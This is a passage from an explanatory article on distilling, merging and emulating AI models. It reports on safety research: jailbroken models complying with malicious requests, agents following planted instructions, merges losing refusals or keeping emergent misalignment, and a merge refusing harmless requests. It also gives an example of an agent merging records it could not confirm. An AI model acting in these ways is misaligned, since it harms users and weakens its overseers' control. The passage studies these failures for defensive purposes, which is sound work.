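Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems, so Toner describes what the companies reported as a breach of contract. US officials have gone further, warning Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, reports that Chinese officials responded at a meeting in Chengdu in July by defending distillation as a standard way to develop AI. They said they were open to acting where it involved theft, but made no concrete commitments.

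American developers also distil other developers' models. *The distillation panic*, published by Interconnects, reports that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese models whose weights are public, and that the American research institute Ai2 distils its Olmo models from a mixture of open and closed ones. It also says that Elon Musk's company xAI had been distilling from OpenAI. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers whose products are built on Chinese open models. Only the xAI case comes close to what Anthropic complained about, because using a model whose licence permits it is different from opening thousands of fraudulent accounts. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the American campaign extends an older story about stolen technology to distillation, to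 prepare the way for further export controls and sanctions.

The two sides also disagree about how much the copying has achieved. A US official told Reuters that the government considers copying the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

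Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. They warned that relying too much on this method could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

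Such documents show that the practice is common, but not how much it improved the leading Chinese models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the number of exchanges a crude measure of impact, because a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student unexpectedly worse and it takes research to find out which ones help. A good teacher can help a lot. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student of R1, for example, did much better at competition mathematics than the same base model trained without a teacher. But DeepSeek owned R1, and the student was much smaller than R1. To measure the effect on a leading model, its developer would have to train it again without the American models' outputs.

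### What happens to the safeguards

Anthropic also predicted in its February post that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" Claude's safeguards, but it reported no test of such a model. "Safeguards" covers two kinds of protection, and copying affects them differently.

Some protections are outside the model. Anthropic and OpenAI run filters that screen requests and replies, watch accounts for signs of misuse, and ban people who break the rules. A student model trained on the original's answers can't learn these protections, and a copy of the weights file wouldn't include them either. The prediction is right to that extent, but every model that a developer releases for download also lacks these protections, including those made without copying another model.

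Refusals that the developer has trained into the model are different, because they appear in its replies. Whether they reach the student depends on what the copier asks. Suppose a copier sends 100,000 programming questions and the teacher refuses 50 of them. Refusals then make up 0.05 per cent of the data, and a copier who wants a skilled programmer will probably throw them away. After that, the student's refusals depend on three things:

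- how often its base model refused before the copying began
- how much of that the new training has worn away, as it did in the chat models that learned from a thousand of R1's worked solutions
- what safety training the copier adds afterwards

If a copier asks harmful questions and keeps the refusals in its training data, the student can learn to refuse too. One study suggested that Alibaba's Qwen-Max-0919 had learned much of Claude's safety behaviour, though its evidence was indirect. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's campaign included asking Claude for replies that avoid subjects such as dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid them. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude to build restrictions of DeepSeek's own choosing. A student may also pick up some of its teacher's attitude to harm from ordinary useful answers, even if it has a different base model, so a student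 with few refusals may still be influenced by the teacher.

The best-known evidence on whether copied models are less safe is an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, published in September 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the test. Agents based on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

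That is a very large difference, but CAISI was comparing finished models from different companies. DeepSeek may simply have done less safety training, which would have had the same result if it had never used another company's outputs. Two experiments already described come closer to the question, and each leaves something open:

| Comparison | Result | What could explain it besides copying |
|---|---|---|
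| DeepSeek's R1-0528 and American models | Complied with 94% and 8% of malicious requests | Different base models, safety training and budgets |
| DeepSeek's four small students of R1 and ordinary chat models | Handled 20% and 80% of harmful requests safely | The students' base models had not had the same training in how to refuse |
| Students of OpenAI's o1-mini, before and after distillation | Less safe afterwards | Any further training might have had this effect |

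The last comparison is the most informative, because it follows the same models through the process and the copier had only another company's answers. None of the three comparisons isolates distillation as the cause. To isolate it, a tester would also have to train the same base model on neutral data, then give both versions the same safety training.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) makes the narrower claim that companies have in practice released distilled models "without proportionally robust safeguards". This could be true even if distillation doesn't affect a model's refusals. A company that copies an ability gets it sooner and more cheaply than one that develops it, and may release it without the safety work that the original developer did. In that case the danger comes from the copier's choices, and the remedy is for the copier to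 add safeguards. Distillation still matters because it gives the ability to more companies, which must then decide whether to add them.

The companies making these claims have a commercial interest in them. Copying helps competitors sell similar models for less, and in the same February post Anthropic argues for export controls on advanced chips, which would hold those competitors back. But blocking distillers also means turning away paying customers. Xu (许) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens. The safety claim may still be true, but the companies' commercial interest is a good reason to give more weight to tests by people who sell neither the original nor the copy.

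### Hiding the reasoning

A student model can learn much more from a reasoning model's written reasoning than from its answers alone. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore hide the exact reasoning from users and show at most a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls this hidden text "protected reasoning" and describes a campaign, first seen in July 2026, to obtain it.

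Anthropic has compared training on a model's exact reasoning with training on summaries of it. Xu reports that a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. A student trained on summaries was still capable, scoring 71.8 per cent, but fixed 43 fewer of the test's 500 bugs. Xu gives no score for the student before either kind of training, so it isn't clear what share of the benefit the summaries removed.

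*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar advantage for exact reasoning in student models trained on coding and defensive security work. This matters for safety as well as sales, because skill at defending a computer system also helps in attacking one.

Both companies report that their newest defences work well. The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, as O’Shei and DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026) report them:

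| Developer | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasoning that distillers obtained, compared with the earlier amount | 100% | 1 to 10% |
| OpenAI | Successful attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI | Successful attempts to extract reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The first row is an estimate from real use, which Anthropic calls early evidence, and it covers only distillers Anthropic has detected. OpenAI's rates come from its own tests with six attacking models, so they may not hold against people who invent new methods. Even so, they imply a big rise in the number of attempts needed. To get 100,000 reasoning records, a copier needs about 185,000 attempts at a success rate of 54 per cent, but 50 million at 0.2 per cent. The copier would have to make those attempts while OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands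 of accounts a week for distillation.

Cutting a student's data by 90 per cent does not cut what it learns by 90 per cent. A campaign that once collected 16 million useful replies would still have 800,000 after losing 95 per cent of them, about as many as DeepSeek used to train its six small students of R1. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) also found that students can improve substantially when the teacher's full reasoning is hidden. Hiding the reasoning slows copying and lowers its quality, but it does not make the copies refuse more.

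Another defence is to show the reasoning but make it less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposes changing how the teacher picks its words, so that the text still leads to a correct answer but teaches a student badly. In one test described in a talk on the paper, the students' accuracy fell from 62 to about 45 per cent with the teacher's accuracy held at 80 per cent. The altered reasoning was mostly sensible, but odd fragments of computer code appeared in school mathematics problems. The speaker expected that a determined copier could get round the method. The three US agencies recommend a similar defence, in which the developer subtly changes its replies to suspected distillers. If the developer wrongly suspected a legitimate customer, that customer would get worse replies without knowing why.

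### What users lose

O'Shei, an engineer who works with AI agents, argues that hiding the reasoning should not become the norm, because users pay for those tokens and the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. For example, an agent asked to tidy up a company's customer database might write in its reasoning that two records look like the same person, that it cannot confirm this, and that it will merge them anyway. Someone who reads this can stop the agent in time. A summary such as "merging duplicate records" would leave out that the agent could not confirm the match.

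Written reasoning was never a complete safeguard. O'Shei accepts that it is not always reliable, and newer models do more of their work without writing it down, so users would lose some of its value anyway. The developer can still read the full record and look for signs of trouble, but it doesn't know what the customer's database should contain. Outside researchers also need access to the record to check the developer's claims about a model.

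The new restrictions also cause smaller problems for customers. With Anthropic's newest models, developers can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation that contains reasoning, although Anthropic acknowledges on a help page that there are legitimate reasons to do so. Developers who rely on this have to change their software. Xu reports that Anthropic's filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests, which could still mean hundreds in every million. Xu also reports that, since September 2026, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests where the error rate is this low.

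A company that cannot see an agent's reasoning can still record the commands the agent runs, limit what it may change, and require a person's approval before it deletes anything. These measures do not depend on the developer's goodwill, but the company can learn of a mistake from the record only after the agent has made it.

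## Model merging: combining weights

Merging requires the weights of every model involved, whereas distillation requires only a model's replies. Many developers publish their weights, and Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *When Skills Meet Safety* that public sites now host tens of thousands of merged models. A developer can, for example, combine a model that is good at mathematics with one that is good at medicine without knowing which weights matter for which skill.

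### The formula for a merge

Suppose a developer has a base model with weights θ_base and several models fine-tuned from it, with weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The task vector of each model is the change that fine-tuning made:

τ_i = θ_i − θ_base

A merge adds these changes to the base model:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁ f(τ₁) + λ₂ f(τ₂) + …

The number λ_i sets how much of each change to include, and f stands for any processing that a merging method applies first. With two models, no processing, and both values of λ set to 0.5, the result is the average of the two models' weights.

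### Why averaging works at all

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually ruins both, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. In one network, the first neuron might respond to cats and the second to dogs. In another, trained from a different random start, it might be the other way round. Each network works because its later weights fit its own order, but their average has two neurons that each respond partly to cats and partly to dogs. Even a layer of ten neurons has more than 3.6 million possible orders, so two separately trained networks will almost never match.

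*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that models fine-tuned from one base avoid this problem because each neuron already has a role when fine-tuning begins and mostly keeps it. Fine-tuning also makes only small changes, usually less than 0.002 per weight, according to *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023).

The fine-tuned models therefore tend to stay in the same basin, a region of possible weights where the loss is low. The loss usually stays low along a straight line between two models in the same basin, but rises between models in different basins. Averaging two models gives the point halfway along that line, so it works if the loss doesn't rise on the way.

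Song and Zheng give a bound on how much worse the average can be:

loss(average) − ½ [loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)] ≤ (L/8) × |θ₁ − θ₂|²

L is a limit on how sharply the loss surface curves. Halving the distance between the models cuts the largest possible penalty to a quarter. But the bound doesn't guarantee that the merged model keeps both skills. If the mathematics model has a low loss on mathematics problems and the medical model has a high one, the bound guarantees only that the merged model's loss on those problems will not be much higher than the midpoint of the two.

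In practice, merges often do better than that, and nobody has fully explained why. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that a merged model's internal features are roughly the sum of its parents' features, but doesn't explain why adding features should produce a model with both skills. An almost linear response to such small changes can't be the whole explanation. When *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced image models with linear approximations of themselves, the merged models became significantly less accurate, so the non-linear parts must contribute too.

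### Averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE

We can compare four common methods on a toy model with three weights. Suppose the first fine-tuned model has the task vector (0.4, −0.2, 0) and the second has (0.2, 0.3, 0.1).

Weight averaging takes the mean of each pair, which gives (0.3, 0.05, 0.05). *Model soups* (2022) showed that averaging several fine-tuned versions of a model often produces a better model than the best single version, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run. In a more selective method, the developer adds one model at a time and keeps it only if the loss on a separate set of examples falls.

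*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced task arithmetic, in which a developer adds, scales or subtracts task vectors. Adding both vectors in full gives (0.6, 0.1, 0.1). Subtracting a vector is meant to remove a skill or habit.

Both methods have trouble with the second weight, where one model's change is −0.2 and the other's is 0.3. The changes nearly cancel, so the merge loses most of what either model learned there. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, found such conflicts even between two models, and more of them as the number of models grew. Their method has three steps:

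1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep only the largest changes, typically the top 20 per cent, and set the rest to zero.
2. **Choose a sign.** For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. **Average what agrees.** Take the mean of the changes that have the chosen sign, ignoring zeros.

Without any trimming, TIES gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.1). Both changes to the first weight are positive, so it takes their mean. The changes to the second weight sum to 0.1, which is positive, so it keeps the second model's full change of 0.3 and discards the first model's −0.2. For the third weight, it ignores the zero and keeps the 0.1.

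Yadav and colleagues tested the methods on T5-large, a language model. Separate models fine-tuned for each task scored 88.8 on average, while a plain average of their weights scored 59.6. TIES recovered much of the lost performance, scoring 76.9 when the team could use some data to choose λ, but it was still about 12 points below the separate models.

DARE, the method that Yu and colleagues proposed, reduces conflicts by deleting most of the changes at random. It sets a share p of each task vector to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.9, each change has a 10 per cent chance of surviving and becomes ten times larger, so its expected value stays the same:

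0.1 × 10τ + 0.9 × 0 = τ

With DARE, Yu and colleagues could delete 90 per cent of the changes to a model's weights, and up to 99 per cent in the largest models, with little effect on test scores. The deletion leaves almost every individual weight wrong, but a neuron adds up thousands of them and the errors largely cancel. If two models each lose 90 per cent of their changes, both keep their change to the same weight only 1 per cent of the time. DARE stops working when the changes are large, and they can reach about 0.03 after a long period of further pretraining.

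| Method | Merged change in the example |
|---|---|
| Weight averaging | (0.3, 0.05, 0.05) |
| Task arithmetic with λ = 1 | (0.6, 0.1, 0.1) |
| TIES without trimming | (0.3, 0.3, 0.1) |
| TIES keeping only each model's largest change | (0.4, 0.3, 0) |
| DARE with p = 0.5, then averaging (one possible draw) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.1) |

In that draw, DARE kept the first model's first change and the second model's other two. Another draw would give different numbers, but the average over all draws is (0.3, 0.05, 0.05), the same result as plain averaging.

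### The first warning about safety

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, gave the first clear warning that a merge can lose its parents' safety training. They merged general chat models with specialists in science, mathematics and biology, then sent each model 1,733 unsafe prompts. Another language model judged whether the replies were safe. An automatic search chose how much of each parent to include, and the table shows the results with TIES:

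| Parents | Safe replies from each parent | Merge tuned for skill only | Merge tuned for skill and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | 91.5%, 64.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3, OpenBioLLM | 97.9%, 48.3% | 79.8% | 96.0% |
| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH | 91.6%, 80.0%, 65.0% | 49.1% | 76.6% |

Two of the merges tuned only for skill were less safe than their least safe parent. The merge of three models gave a safe reply less than half the time, while its least safe parent did so 65 per cent of the time. Someone who tested the parents and expected the merge to fall between them would have badly overestimated its safety.

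The loss of safety did not improve the merge's skill. When the team chose the settings for the same three models by trying many combinations, 76.5 per cent of the merge's replies were safe, and it scored slightly higher on both skill tests than the merge from the automatic search. That search had found a poor mixture, and its target did not penalise unsafe replies.

Hammoud and colleagues addressed this by adding safety to that target. They had an uncensored model write harmful questions, collected refusals from the parents, and made the search favour mixtures that reproduced both those refusals and the specialists' answers. All three merges became much safer, with little or no loss of skill. The method works only if at least one parent refuses reliably, and the merges were still less safe than the safest parent, by 15 points in the third case.

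### Merges that look equally safe

Hammoud and colleagues sent each harmful request once, in a fixed form. A determined user will try other wordings, so Ma and colleagues built SkillSafe-Bench to compare merges on fixed prompts and under attack. They made 120 merged models from three base models, two added skills, four merging methods and five values of λ. One skill was mathematics, and the other came from an "uncensored" model, whose refusals someone had deliberately removed.

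On 400 fixed harmful requests, the attack success rate was 20 per cent for the base model Qwen2.5-7B and 17 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the mathematics skill did not weaken their refusals. The rates fell, to about 9 and 7 per cent at the lowest, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of the drop to how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. The uncensored skill raised the rates to as high as 61 and 54 per cent. Mistral-7B, which already complied with 48 per cent of requests, became less safe with either skill.

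The four merging methods gave almost the same results. This may be because each merge added only one skill, so TIES had no conflicts between skills to resolve.

The mathematics merges of Qwen and Llama had both complied with at most 10 per cent of the fixed requests, but Qwen's were much more vulnerable to attack. The team's automated attack succeeded on 40 per cent of requests with Qwen and 12 per cent with Llama. A set of publicly known jailbreaks succeeded 66 to 76 per cent of the time on Qwen's merges and 22 to 24 per cent on Llama's.

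Anyone who saw only these figures might blame the merging. The unmerged models show that much of the weakness was there before:

| Base model | Base, fixed prompts | Base, jailbreaks | Mathematics merge, fixed prompts | Mathematics merge, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 76% | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 54% | 14% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 64% | 2% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 16% | 14% | 14% |

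Gemma looked like the safest model on fixed prompts, but jailbreaks worked on it almost two thirds of the time both before and after merging, so the merged model inherited this weakness. The larger Qwen model may be a partial exception, since jailbreaks worked on it 16 percentage points more often after merging. That is a difference of only 8 of the 50 requests in the jailbreak test, so chance could explain some of it.

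A merge can also weaken robustness that the base model had. When Ma and colleagues added the uncensored skill to Phi-4-mini, the jailbreak success rate rose from 16 to 72 per cent. Developers therefore need to test both the base model and the merge under attack, because they can't infer either result from the other or from tests with fixed prompts.

The developers and researchers who made all these merges meant no harm. But someone can deliberately build models that each pass safety tests and become unsafe when merged, according to research that Ma and colleagues cite.

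### What merging does to emergent misalignment

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied behaviour that nobody had trained directly, unlike the refusal of harmful requests, which developers train on purpose. They used models that others had fine-tuned on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. These models gave harmful answers to questions on their own subject, as trained. They also showed emergent misalignment, giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

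All the merges in the study combined LoRA changes to the same base model. In the first test, both parents were misaligned, one from medical and the other from financial data. If misalignment passed to the merge in proportion to each parent's share, parents that misbehaved 40 and 20 per cent of the time would produce an equal mix that misbehaved 30 per cent of the time. The measured merges kept 83 to 96 per cent of the amount expected in this way. In the second test, the team merged a misaligned model with a harmless one, and measured how much of the misaligned model's own rate remained:

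| Share of the partner in the merge | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% |

When a misaligned model was merged with a benign one, the misalignment fell much faster than the misaligned model's share of the merge. A merge with a 60 per cent share of the misaligned model kept only 5 to 10 per cent of the broad misbehaviour, and an equal mix kept about 1 per cent. But merging two misaligned models from different sources doesn't cancel out their misalignment, even if their training data had nothing in common.

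The narrow harm lasted longer than the broad misalignment. In the Qwen merge with 40 per cent of a benign partner, 10 per cent of the broad misalignment remained, compared with 37 per cent of the bad medical advice. Broad misalignment is often the clue that something is wrong with a model, but someone who tested this merge with general questions would find almost nothing wrong, even though it could still give patients dangerous answers about their symptoms.

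Zhou and Rodolà compared the two kinds of harm in 28 combinations of model and mixing share. The broad kind had clearly faded further than the narrow kind in 22 of them, and the other six showed no clear difference. Merging with two other benign models gave the same pattern.

The team had scaled each partner's changes to the same size as the misaligned model's to keep the comparison fair. Without this scaling, a mathematics partner gave similar results, but a partner fine-tuned for retrieval (finding relevant information) removed both kinds of harm even when it made up only 10 per cent of the merge. The outcome of a real merge therefore depends heavily on the size of each model's changes.

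The choice of method mattered more here than in SkillSafe-Bench. Plain averaging and DARE preserved the most of both harms, and TIES preserved the least. With 10 per cent of a benign partner merged in, averaging left 85 per cent of Qwen's broad misalignment and TIES left 48 per cent. TIES still isn't a good way to clean up a suspicious model, because it also left 66 per cent of the bad medical advice, so the same false reassurance could result.

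Trimming small changes does not remove the fault either. When Zhou and Rodolà kept only the largest quarter of the changes in the Qwen model, without merging, 74 per cent of its broad misalignment and 86 per cent of its narrow harm survived. When they kept a random quarter, both disappeared, though they do not seem to have scaled up the remaining changes, as DARE does. In tests that kept random parts of different sizes, the narrow behaviour always survived better. It seems to be stored more redundantly, so a merge has to disturb more of the weights to remove it.

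A second set of experiments tested whether merging can create an ability that neither parent has. The experiments used activation oracles, which are models trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about that model. One parent had been trained to classify activations and the other to answer questions about hidden instructions. An oracle trained on both tasks together was able to find a secret word that another model was concealing, although it had not been trained to do so. It succeeded in 23.7 per cent of cases, while neither parent succeeded in more than 9.5 per cent. The best merge found the word in only 12.6 per cent of cases, although it kept 84 per cent of the jointly trained oracle's skill at classification.

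The joint training had changed the weights in directions that neither parent's training had. On Qwen3-8B, the best combination of the parents' changes could reproduce only 37 per cent of the joint model's change, measured by its squared size, and no choice of λ can reproduce the rest. A developer who wants a merged model to detect hidden behaviour may therefore have to train that ability jointly.

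These results cover only LoRA merges in a few models, and other language models judged the answers. A person agreed with the judgments on 90 per cent of a sample of 62 replies. Merges of fully fine-tuned models also change weights that LoRA leaves unchanged, so they may behave differently.

### When refusal overwrites judgement

Full fine-tuning can cause a different problem, in which one safety skill overwhelms another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B. One learned to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale and was correct 77 per cent of the time. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks and refused 88 per cent of them.

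Equal merges kept refusal almost intact, at 81 to 85 per cent depending on the method. Correct grading fell to 12.9 per cent at best, and to less than 1 per cent with TIES, while guessing among the four levels would give 25 per cent. The base model, which had never learned the scale, scored 0.3 per cent, so the test probably also measures whether a model gives a grade at all. Either way, the merged models could no longer apply the grading skill of one parent. They also refused about a fifth to a quarter of harmless requests, compared with 7 per cent for the base model.

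The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so the two sets of weight changes were not opposed. But the refusal model had trained on 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000, and the refusal model's changes were four to five times larger in every layer. Averaging a large change with a small one gives a result close to half the large one. TIES favours large changes even more, because it uses the sign of the larger change when two conflict.

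To test this explanation, the team retrained the refusal model on only 9,000 examples. Grading still failed with three of the four methods. The fourth, which combines DARE and TIES, now graded 20 per cent of requests correctly but refused only 29 per cent of jailbreaks. Size evidently matters, but making the datasets equal did not produce a merge with both skills. The experiment covers one very small model and one pair of skills, so larger models may do better. A developer can at least compare the sizes of the task vectors before merging, which takes little time and no test data.

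### Adding safety back by merging

The same arithmetic can make a model safer after specialist training has made it less safe. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, mix a specialist's task vector with an alignment vector, the change in weights that made a base model safe. Llama-3 specialists in medicine and finance became substantially safer, with little or no loss on tests of their subjects. The method requires no new training, but the developer needs the weights of a well-aligned model from the same base.

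Ma and colleagues tried removing the harmful part of a task vector before merging. They estimated the direction in which the weights differ between a normal model and an uncensored version of it, then subtracted the part of the new task vector that lay along that direction. If a model had two weights and this direction changed only the first, a task vector of (0.3, 0.4) would become (0, 0.4).

This filter barely changed ordinary skills, because only about 0.1 per cent of a mathematics, coding or medical task vector lay along the refusal direction, compared with 99 per cent for the uncensored skill. With Qwen as the base, the repair cut the attack success rate on fixed prompts from 46 to 18 per cent, about the level of the unmerged model, while the score on mathematics problems stayed at 80 per cent. Under the automated attack, the success rate fell from 54 to 36 per cent.

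The repair works well only on models uncensored by the method used to find the direction. A model uncensored by ordinary fine-tuning had almost none of its change along that direction. Merging it into Qwen raised the success rate on fixed prompts from 20 to 47 per cent, and the repair lowered the rate only to 45. Finding little change along the direction is therefore no evidence that a model is safe to merge. The repair also can't make a merge safer than a weak base model. With Mistral, 66 per cent of automated attacks still succeeded after the repair.

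### Better calibration at the price of safety

Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into a helpful assistant, often makes the model overconfident. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) found in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that merging the assistant with its own base model reduces this overconfidence. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam, the gap for Google's Gemma-3-12B rose from 2 percentage points before instruction tuning to 53 afterwards.

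| Share of the assistant in the merge | 0% (base model) | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | 42.4% | 44.1% | 41.4% | 39.8% |
| Calibration error (points) | 2 | 27 | 43 | 53 |
| Instructions followed | 19.4% | 47.5% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| Safety score on a toxicity test | 43.2 | 43.3 | 58.2 | 86.4 |

The equal mix was more accurate than either parent and had half the assistant's calibration error, but it followed far fewer instructions and lost all the safety that instruction tuning had added. A merge with 10 per cent of the base model followed almost as many instructions as the assistant, but its safety score fell by 28 points, about two thirds of the gain from instruction tuning. A developer who checked only accuracy, calibration and instruction-following would probably consider this merge an improvement and miss its largest drawback.

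When Zhou and Rodolà merged a misaligned model with one that was not misaligned, the misalignment faded quickly. The effects of safety training faded in the same way here. Merging weakens a behaviour that the other model lacks, whether or not the developer wants to keep it.

Hu and colleagues advise thorough safety tests before anyone uses such a merge. They also argue that it poses no new risk to the public, because the base model is already available and any merge is at least as safe. Their figures for Qwen2.5-7B don't quite support this. The base model scored 60.3 on the toxicity test, and every merge scored slightly lower, between 57.8 and 59.3. Even if a merge were as safe as the base model, people given it in place of the assistant, which scored 82.8, would have a less safe model.

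## Brain emulation: copying structure

Copying a brain requires measuring its cells and connections, because it has no equivalent of the weight files used to merge models. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lays out a plan for doing this. Its central hypothesis is that a team could copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought. Under this hypothesis, intelligence would emerge in the copy if the team had an accurate database of the brain's parts and connections and the correct rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next.

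They separate emulation from simulation. Suppose x(t) is the state of a brain at time t, such as the voltage of every neuron. Two functions then describe what the brain does:

x(t + 1) = f(input, x(t))

output(t) = g(x(t))

A simulation of a brain gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means. In an emulation, the internal states also follow one another as the brain's do. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues illustrate the difference in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* with a language model trained on someone's diary. If a friend asked the model about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. By this definition, behavioural clones and distilled student models are simulations.

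A brain emulation doesn't have to match the original brain exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences between the copy and the original soon grow. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that the copy stay within the range of things the original might have done.

The plan also depends on scale separation, the idea that details below a certain size stop mattering. A programmer can predict a computer's results from its ones and zeros without following the electrons. Nobody can predict a turbulent river without following its small eddies, because they change the large ones. If brains also lack scale separation, emulation is not feasible. Most experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford thought the right level of detail for a brain lay between the firing of each neuron and the chemistry inside it.

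### From a living brain to a running model

Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers have to record its activity and the animal's behaviour first. Then they go through six steps:

1. Preserve the brain with chemicals that hold its finest structures in place.
2. Scan it. In the usual method, a machine cuts slices tens of nanometres thick and an electron microscope photographs them. The thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres wide.
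3. Trace the wiring. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the places where it has split one neuron or joined two. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect and through how many synapses.
4. Assign properties to each cell, such as how easily it fires and whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours.
5. Simulate the network, with enough memory to hold the state of every neuron and synapse.
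6. Compare the model with the living animal, using recordings that played no part in building it. Researchers can also put the model in a virtual body and see whether it behaves as the animal does.

The third step has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. But Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, puts the cost for mice above $1,000 per neuron. At that price, the roughly 70 million neurons of one mouse would cost at least $70 billion.

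The fourth step needs more than money, because electron microscope images show a synapse's shape but little of its chemistry, which helps determine the connection's strength. Expansion microscopy, an alternative, swells the tissue until a light microscope can show its synapses. It can also show molecules that researchers have labelled. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 forum discussion of a plan to emulate a human brain, considers tagging many kinds of receptor with fluorescent barcodes. It gives a shortage of usable barcodes as the most likely reason for that approach to fail.

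The last step is hardest for large brains. Schons expects that recording every neuron in a mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever. A team might therefore finish a mouse emulation without a complete recording to check it against.

### What existing models reproduce

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Largest share recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
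| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | All | About 50% | Crawling and other basic behaviour |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Scanned, tracing unfinished | About 80% | Swimming in response to visual motion |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All | About 1% | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre | About 2% | Activity in part of the visual cortex |
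| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre | Almost none | No particular person's brain |

Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans since 1986, yet Schons describes its digital versions' behaviour as limited and often inaccurate. The diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how each neuron responds, and signals in living worms don't spread as the anatomy alone would predict.

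The mouse model covers about 52,000 neurons. Its builders inferred the connections from several datasets and adjusted them until the model's activity resembled recordings, so it is not a copy of any one mouse. Researchers have fully checked the tracing of only 104 human neurons. A separate hardware test ran a human-scale network on about 14,000 graphics processors, 120 times slower than real time. The network used simplified neurons and did not copy any person's wiring.

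### The claim of an uploaded fly

On 8 March, Andregg (2026) announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the San Francisco company Eon Systems had uploaded a fruit fly. He wrote that the upload had "91% behavior accuracy" and required only the fly's wiring, the number of synapses in each connection, a map of which neurons excite or inhibit others, and a simple neuron model.

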